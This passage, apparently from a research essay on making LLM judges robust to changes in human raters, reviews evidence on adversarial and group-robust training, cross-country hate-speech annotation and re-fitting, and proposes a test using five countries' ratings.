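Image classifiers can also get worse at radii too small to change what a picture shows. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on how much each pixel value could change, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Accuracy on these images was 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% with a radius of 8/255, the usual choice in research on attacks.

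People can still recognise the object in an image perturbed by 8/255, so incorrect labels are an unlikely cause of the 8.9-point drop. Kireev and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, citing Tsipras and colleagues' 2019 paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. As the radius grows, the network becomes less accurate on ordinary images, and eventually its accuracy on corrupted images falls too.

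Such a trade-off can arise in a simple case. Suppose a judge can rely either on one strong cue, which is right 90% of the time, or on the average of 400 weak cues. Each weak cue averages 0.1 for a good answer and −0.1 for a bad one, with a standard deviation of 1. If the weak cues are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

An adversary that can shift every cue by 0.02 in the wrong direction lowers the accuracy of the weak cues to 94.5%. Shifts of 0.05 lower it to 84.1%, and shifts of 0.2 to 2.3%. The strong cue is always 1 or −1, so shifts this small never change its sign. If the judge has to rely on either the weak cues or the strong cue, adversarial training favours the weak cues for shifts of 0.02 and the strong cue for shifts of 0.05 or more. Switching to the strong cue lowers accuracy on unchanged answers from 97.7% to 90%.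 More training data would not recover the lost accuracy, because the judge now ignores informative cues. Ignoring the weak cues would be an advantage if the next group of raters did not care about them.

The trade-off is often mild at small radii. Goodfellow and colleagues, and later Miyato and colleagues, reduced the error on clean data with adversarial training. At the best radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.3% on clean images but rose by about 8 points on corrupted ones. AdvProp, a method that normalises clean and perturbed images separately during training, kept clean accuracy at 94.7% and reached 82.9% on corrupted images, so part of the loss comes from the training procedure and is avoidable.

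Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness affect performance on new tasks separately. One of their networks had an ImageNet accuracy of 77.4% after ordinary training and 66.1% after adversarial training at a radius of 3. After retraining on CIFAR-10, however, the robust version was more accurate, at 98.7% against 97.8%. Among six networks trained at that radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. The loss of ImageNet accuracy therefore still hurt performance on CIFAR-10, but robustness helped more.

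A badly chosen radius can make adversarial training look useless. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues reply that earlier studies had tested existing robust networks without adjusting the radius. Their reply is convincing for CIFAR-10, but tuning the radius helped much less on ImageNet-100, which has larger images. There, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to only 47.7% with a limit on the change to each pixel, and to 48.4% with a limit on the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation.

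Adding random noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images also worked well, giving 85.0% accuracy on corrupted images, against 83.4% for the best Euclidean adversary. Noise was one of the test corruptions, however, which gave this method an advantage. When every training image contained noise, accuracy was only 80.5%, because the network had adapted to that amount of noise and did worse with less. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the adversary can make changes of any size up to the radius.

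The best radius also depends on what the developer measures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely as the radius grew, even at radii where accuracy fell. Kireev and colleagues expected this, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. A developer who used calibration alone to choose the radius for a judge would similarly choose one that is too large.

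These experiments also show that training on a perturbation set can help with changes outside the set. The best Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, but the corruptions moved the images about ten times that far. If the same holds for raters, a developer who expects opinion on an item to move from 80/20 to 50/50 may not need a radius of 0.42, which would cover the full shift. However, the corruptions were not chosen to fool the network, and a systematic change of opinion might be harder to withstand.

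### Choosing a radius with held-out raters

Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train with several radii on part of the data and keep the one that works best on the rest. The developer of a judge also has to decide whether to hold out items, individual raters or groups of raters.

If the developer is concerned that too few people rated each item, they can hold out some of each item's raters. With five raters per item, the judge could train on four ratings and predict the fifth. The average log loss over many items still gives a fair comparison between radii. The final judge would train on all five ratings, which have slightly less sampling error. If the best radius is proportional to that error, it should shrink to $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$ times its earlier value, for example from 0.25 to 0.22.

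For preference shift, the developer should hold out whole groups of raters. A company with ratings from crowd workers, nurses and doctors could train on two groups and test on the third, repeating this for each group. A random split would put all three groups in both halves, so it could not show whether the adversary helps with unfamiliar raters. The groups should also rate the same items, so that only the raters change. Some evidence from images suggests that a radius chosen on one kind of shift suits others. Kireev and colleagues got the same results whether they chose their settings on the test corruptions or on a separate set.

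A developer could also estimate the radius from the distances between groups of raters. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) considers a model that predicts the radius from features of the dataset. It proves that if this radius is at least the true distance with probability $1-\beta$, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss with at least the same probability. By analogy, the developer could choose a radius that covers 90% of the observed distances. The guarantee would hold only if the next group differed from the old ones by a similar amount.

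Such distances are easy to overestimate when few people rate each item. If two panels of five are drawn from the same population, split 80/20, the distance between their observed shares will typically be about $\sqrt{0.32/5 + 0.32/5} \approx 0.36$. A developer might mistake this for a large preference shift. Subtracting the expected sampling error from the squared distance corrects for it on average. Even after this correction, a smaller radius may give a lower loss, so the distance is more useful for choosing a range of radii to test than for setting the final one.

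That range should extend until the loss rises at both ends. Kireev and colleagues widened their grids whenever the best value was at the edge, except in one case where even the smallest amount of noise did harm.

Finding the exact best radius is rarely worth the effort. In the example of the unanimous item, raising the radius from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers the divergence by 0.010. The earlier estimate put the standard deviation of the difference between two training runs at about 0.037. If that is right, an average gain of this size would need more than 50 pairs of runs to reach twice its standard error. It is more practical to use the smallest radius whose loss is within the noise of the lowest, because large radii have sometimes made training unstable.

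Salman and colleagues chose the radius with one set of random seeds and measured the final accuracy with another, so a lucky run could not inflate their results. A judge's developer should likewise choose the radius with one group of raters and measure the final accuracy with another.

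## Whether the protection holds when human evaluation really changes

Chen and colleagues claim that their adversary makes a judge more robust to shifts in real-world human evaluation. Their test only added random noise to ratings from the same people, so it says little about new raters. The case for adversarial training as protection against a real change in human evaluation needs four premises:

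1. The future human rating distribution lies inside the perturbation set.
2. Training lowers the judge's loss throughout that set.
3. The lower worst-case loss carries over to the change that actually happens.
4. The cost on unchanged data is acceptable.

### How far ratings move when the raters change

The clearest way to observe a preference shift is to have several populations rate the same items. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether 1,580 online posts were hate speech. Five people in each country rated every post, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, two countries gave the same label to 78.8% of the posts, with agreement ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

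Most of this disagreement is probably sampling error. For each post, the researchers also drew two random panels of five from the 25 ratings, ignoring country, and these panels disagreed 19% of the time. Drawing the panels from different countries raised disagreement by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 7 points for Singapore and South Africa. This comparison understates the effect of country, because the random panels mixed countries and some of their disagreement is cultural too. The result still favours the premise that future ratings lie in the perturbation set. A radius wide enough to cover the sampling error of five raters would probably also cover many changes of country.

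Even so, changing the raters affected the judges' accuracy. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Asking it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve its match with the Singaporean labels, which was then 73.3%. Some of the gap may come from recruitment, because the researchers used a different crowdsourcing platform in Singapore than in the other countries.

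Replacing crowd workers with an expert panel may change the judgments far more than switching to crowd workers from another country. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, expect LLM judges to become outdated as guidelines and users' expectations change, but they don't measure how fast this happens.

Vandenburgh offers a way to decide which changes the set should cover. He ties robustness to what philosophers call safety, the condition that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. By that standard, the set should contain the populations that could easily end up doing the rating, even if their ratings are far from the old ones.

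### Changes that all go the same way

An adversary that perturbs each item separately best models a change of raters if opinion shifts independently from item to item. Lee and colleagues' data show some shift in a common direction. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of posts that only the first country called hateful with the number that only the second did. The two numbers would be about equal if neither country tended to call more posts hateful, but they differed significantly for eight of the ten pairs of countries. With this many posts, even a modest difference is significant. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on about 411 posts, and a split of 226 to 185 would be enough.

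*Multi3Hate* (2024), a study of hate speech that combines images and text, illustrates how much judgments can differ between groups of annotators. Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of the samples as hate speech, while American annotators labelled 51% that way.

Other differences were specific to the post. Two members of Lee's team examined 400 posts on which raters from different countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on divisive topics. One post mentioned the repeal of "377A" without explaining that this was Singapore's law against sex between men, so raters elsewhere may not have understood it. Changing the raters therefore seems to shift judgments partly in a way shared across posts and partly in ways that depend on the individual post.

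A simple calculation shows why the common movement is a problem. Suppose stricter new raters add 0.5 to the log-odds of "hateful" on every post. The table compares a judge that matches the old raters exactly with one trained against the exact item-by-item adversary at a radius of 0.25.

| | Ordinary judge (matches old raters) | Adversarially trained judge | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20.0% | 17.3% | 29.2% |
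| Post B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Post C | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| Mean KL divergence from new raters | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0 |

The adversarially trained judge is slightly further from the new raters than the ordinary judge is, even though the new ratings differ from the old ones by only 0.10 to 0.17, well inside the radius. Adversarial training lowered the average worst-case divergence from 0.118 to 0.099. But the training moved each post's rating in whichever direction increased the judge's divergence most, while the new raters rated all three posts higher.

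One could instead make the adversary shift every post's log-odds by the same amount, up to 0.5. But the adversary could still choose between stricter and more lenient raters, so the best judge would compromise between the two and predict 78.8% for post C, close to the starting value. Finding out which way opinion moved requires ratings from the new population.

The best reply is that real judges rarely match the old raters this well. Many are overconfident, which increases their error whichever way opinion moves. Suppose all five old raters call a post hateful, but only 70% of the new population would. A judge that predicts 99% has a divergence of 0.78 from the new raters, while one that predicts 93.3%, the exact adversarial solution at a radius of 0.25, has a divergence of 0.25. The adversarial solution does protect the judge here, but label smoothing provides the same protection on such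 an item.

### A lower loss with the same choices

Min-max training lowers only the highest loss in the set, so the premise that training lowers the loss throughout the set is not literally true. If a judge only has to pick the better of two answers, even lowering the worst-case loss may not change its picks.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, analyse an adversary that reweights examples within a limit on KL divergence or a related measure. When the loss simply counts mistakes, the adversary moves weight from the examples the classifier gets right to those it gets wrong, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise a 10% error rate to 26% and a 15% error rate to 33%. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate always has a lower worst-case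 error rate too, unless the adversary can push both classifiers to 100%. The classifier that is most accurate on the training distribution is therefore also the most robust.

Developers usually train judges with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because counting mistakes gives no gradient to follow. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of smooth losses that includes cross-entropy. If the model can represent any function and training has access to the true data distribution, robust training has a solution that makes the same choices as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a restricted model, the choices may differ. But for a classifier with a single output score, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, which in preference data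 include careless ratings.

In the earlier example of reweighted comparisons, the adversary lowered the judge's prediction from 80% to 53%, but the judge still picked the majority's answer. If doctors replace the crowd workers and only 40% of them prefer that answer, both the ordinary and the robust judge pick the wrong one.

However, the robust judge predicts the doctors' ratings much better, with a divergence of 0.035 instead of 0.382. Hu and colleagues' results concern choices, but they note that reweighting can help in regression, where the model trains on the same loss that matters in use. A judge that reports the share of raters on each side is closer to regression. So robust training may help predict how divided people are but do little to help predict which answer they prefer.

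The later experiments with reweighted reward models are consistent with this, since in repeated runs even the best radius barely raised average accuracy.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

Image classifiers provide the largest body of evidence on whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique to increase robustness.

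They first separated robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new data, but the first is more robust. Among models trained without a robustness technique, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on new data closely. Taori and colleagues write this prediction as $\beta$ and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

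$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

One source of new data was ImageNetV2, which reproduces the original test set with new photographs. Effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some models trained on far more data did slightly better, and the best of them reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

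There were exceptions. On two sets of video frames, where neighbouring frames look almost identical, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But they had lost so much accuracy overall that they did worse on the hardest frames than comparable ordinary models, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. The better exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Adversarial training can help with a natural change, even one that looks nothing like the adversary's, but success on artificial changes did not predict which natural ones it would help with.

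A preference shift is also harder than any of these tests in one respect, because the correct answer changes. A classifier should give the same label to a photograph and a painting of a dog, but a judge that still gives its old answer after raters change their minds is wrong.

### Attacks modelled on human ones

Artificial changes have worked better when researchers modelled them on real ones. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT-Large, a text classifier that is small and old by current standards. The main dataset was ANLI, a language-inference task in which people wrote sentences to fool a classifier, with a newer classifier in each of three rounds.

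The researchers trained on the attacks from the first round and generated more with T5, another language model. In the simpler of their two methods, direct imitation, they trained T5 to write the attacking sentence when given the correct label and the text that the sentence referred to. In the other, ICE, they used a small classifier to steer each new word towards the correct label. For comparison, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replaced individual words in the human attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

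| Added to the human attacks from round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 (unseen) | Round 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |

The imitated attacks raised accuracy on both unseen rounds, although different methods gave the best results, 43.4% and 40.2%. The word replacements lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it slightly on the third. That small rise may mean little, because guessing among three labels would score about 33%, and a classifier can rise from 29% towards 33% just by becoming less consistently wrong.

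The gains were much smaller on hate speech. Sinha and colleagues measured the probability that the classifier ranks a hateful post above a harmless one. ICE raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the two unseen rounds, each a gain of about one standard error. Direct imitation and the word replacements left it unchanged or lowered it slightly.

Distance poorly predicted which attacks would help. By a standard measure of similarity between sets of texts, TextFooler's attacks were closer to the second human round than those from direct imitation, yet training on them reduced accuracy on that round. If this also holds for ratings, a radius chosen to match the distance between two populations may still give the wrong kind of protection.

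The imitation methods also needed real examples of the change, and they had 16,900 human attacks to learn from. With about 1,000, direct imitation still reached 36.5% and 36.1% on the unseen rounds, but with 200 it did no better than training without imitation. The same crowdsourcing procedure produced all three rounds, so the future attacks had something in common with the past ones. For a judge, the closest equivalent would be an adversary that imitates how earlier groups of raters differed from each other. That might work for another similar group, but probably not for an unprecedented change.

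### What the protection costs if nothing changes

Adversarial training with a small perturbation radius usually does little harm to performance on unchanged data. Chen and colleagues' adversary even tended to reduce the divergence from the original raters. A stronger adversary can do much more harm, as it did for the reweighted reward models. Training on Sinha and colleagues' imitated attacks lowered accuracy on the two ordinary language-inference datasets the classifier was first trained on.

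Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how likely the change is. In the example of the crowd workers and doctors, the robust judge has a divergence of 0.157 if the crowd workers stay and 0.035 if the doctors replace them. The ordinary judge has a divergence of 0 in the first case and 0.382 in the second. The robust judge therefore has the lower expected divergence only if the change is more than 31% likely. With a smaller change of opinion, the probability would have to be higher.

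A developer who considers the change that likely has good reason to ask some doctors now.

### More raters, known groups and new ratings

The simplest alternative to training against an adversary is to collect more ratings per item, which is also the most direct way to reduce sampling error. If a population splits 80/20, two panels of five raters reach the same majority 89% of the time, and two panels of 25 almost always do. But more ratings don't help with a preference shift unless some of the extra raters come from the new population.

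If the dataset already contains several known groups of raters, training can minimise the highest average loss among them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; z_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of ratings from group $g$. This is known as group DRO. Its adversary can shift weight between whole groups but cannot single out individual ratings, so a few careless raters have less influence. It also follows the general advice of Hu and colleagues, who recommend building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the perturbation set.

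Suppose crowd workers split 80/20 on a pair of answers and doctors split 40/60. If the loss is KL divergence, the best compromise is to predict that 61% prefer the first answer, which has a divergence of 0.086 from each group. The divergence is also at most 0.086 for any mixture of the two groups, but it is higher for a third group in which only 20% prefer the first answer. A judge that receives the rater's group as an input could instead predict 80% for crowd workers and 40% for doctors.

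The evidence for group-based methods is mixed. Taori and colleagues cite work in which group DRO raised the accuracy of image models on the group where they were least accurate. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, in which ordinary training did at least as well as eight methods designed to learn from several domains and generalise to a new one.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada by fine-tuning a shared one on each country's preferences. One version uses all of a country's preferences, and another uses only those that a filter identifies as specific to that country. The main limitation of this approach is that it needs enough participants from each group, and several other countries had too few to include.

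Re-fitting can require little computation. Janusko and colleagues use soft prompt tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and learns 32 vectors to place before its input. These vectors have the same form as word embeddings but need not correspond to words. They trained the vectors on 9,615 chatbot responses, each rated by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation on five-point scales. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

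Agreement rose for all four language models on all three scales. On toxicity, the smallest Qwen model went from −0.75 to 0.74. Agreement was low before training partly because the judges misinterpreted the scale. Without training, the larger Qwen model's agreement on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 when it was given the full annotation guidelines instead of a short rubric.

The tuned judges transferred less well to ToxiGen, a separate set of toxicity ratings. The best agreement there was 0.62, and the next best model reached 0.41. Both the texts and the raters were new, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a change in preferences. Janusko and colleagues propose recalibrating periodically as annotation policies change, but they did not refit a judge after the raters changed. They also trained on the rounded average rating, which discards the disagreement among raters that Chen and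 colleagues set out to predict.

Re-fitting the judge to the stricter raters in the earlier example only requires learning one number, the 0.5 added to every post's log-odds. With $n$ independent ratings from the new population, the expected divergence after re-fitting is about $1/(2n)$. With 200 ratings it would be 0.0025, about a tenth of the ordinary judge's 0.023. Changes specific to individual posts would need many more ratings, but even a small sample would show which way the new raters lean.

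Le and colleagues don't allow re-fitting in their tests. This makes sense when nobody can supply new ratings yet, for example because the future raters are unknown. There are then fewer alternatives to adversarial training, although label smoothing is still one.

### An experiment with two populations of raters

Lee and colleagues' posts would make a good test of adversarial training because people in five countries rated the same posts. There are also only two labels, so the worst case can be calculated exactly with a formula, which avoids the errors an incomplete search could introduce.

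Researchers could train a judge on the Australian ratings, choose its settings using the British ratings, and keep the South African ratings for the final test. All three groups were recruited on the same platform, so a difference in platform could not explain any difference between them. The Singapore ratings could serve as a second, larger shift, with the caveat about their platform. The test posts should also be new to the judge. Splitting the 1,580 posts into five parts and leaving out each part in turn would allow every post to be used for testing.

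The experiment should compare the following judges, all built on the same language model:

- ordinary training on the Australian shares, with and without temperature scaling;
- adversarial training at radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0;
- label smoothing, with amounts that produce a similar range of confidence;
- the ordinary judge, re-fitted with 200 South African ratings of training posts;
- a judge trained on all the South African ratings of the training posts, as an upper limit.

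Each judge should then face both the Australian and the South African ratings of the test posts. A judge that improves equally on both has become better in general, without gaining any special protection against the change. The quantity of interest is therefore the improvement over ordinary training on the new raters minus the improvement on the old ones. For one post, let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of each population that call it hateful, and let $q_0$ and $q$ be the predictions of the ordinary and the protected judge. If the improvement is a reduction in KL divergence, the difference simplifies to

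$$\big(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}\big)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right).$$

This quantity is positive only when the training method moved the judge's prediction in the same direction as the raters moved. Training against an adversary that has never seen the new raters can do this on average if opinion tends to become less lopsided, because it also makes the judge less certain about unanimous items. Label smoothing has the same effect, so the most important comparison is between adversarial training and label smoothing. The sampling error of five raters again cancels on average.

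If training runs vary as much as the earlier estimate suggests, about 14 pairs of runs are needed for an average improvement of 0.02 to be twice its standard error. The posts and raters also vary, so the researchers should resample both when they calculate the uncertainty.

If adversarial training beats label smoothing on the South African ratings, and its difference is positive at the radius chosen on the British ratings, that would be the first direct support for using it against this kind of preference shift. If the two methods tie, label smoothing is the better choice because it takes almost no extra computation. If 200 new ratings do better than either method, a developer who can reach the new raters should pay for their ratings. The test covers only judgments of hate speech, so a company would still need to repeat it with its own crowd workers and experts before relying on the result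 for chatbot answers.
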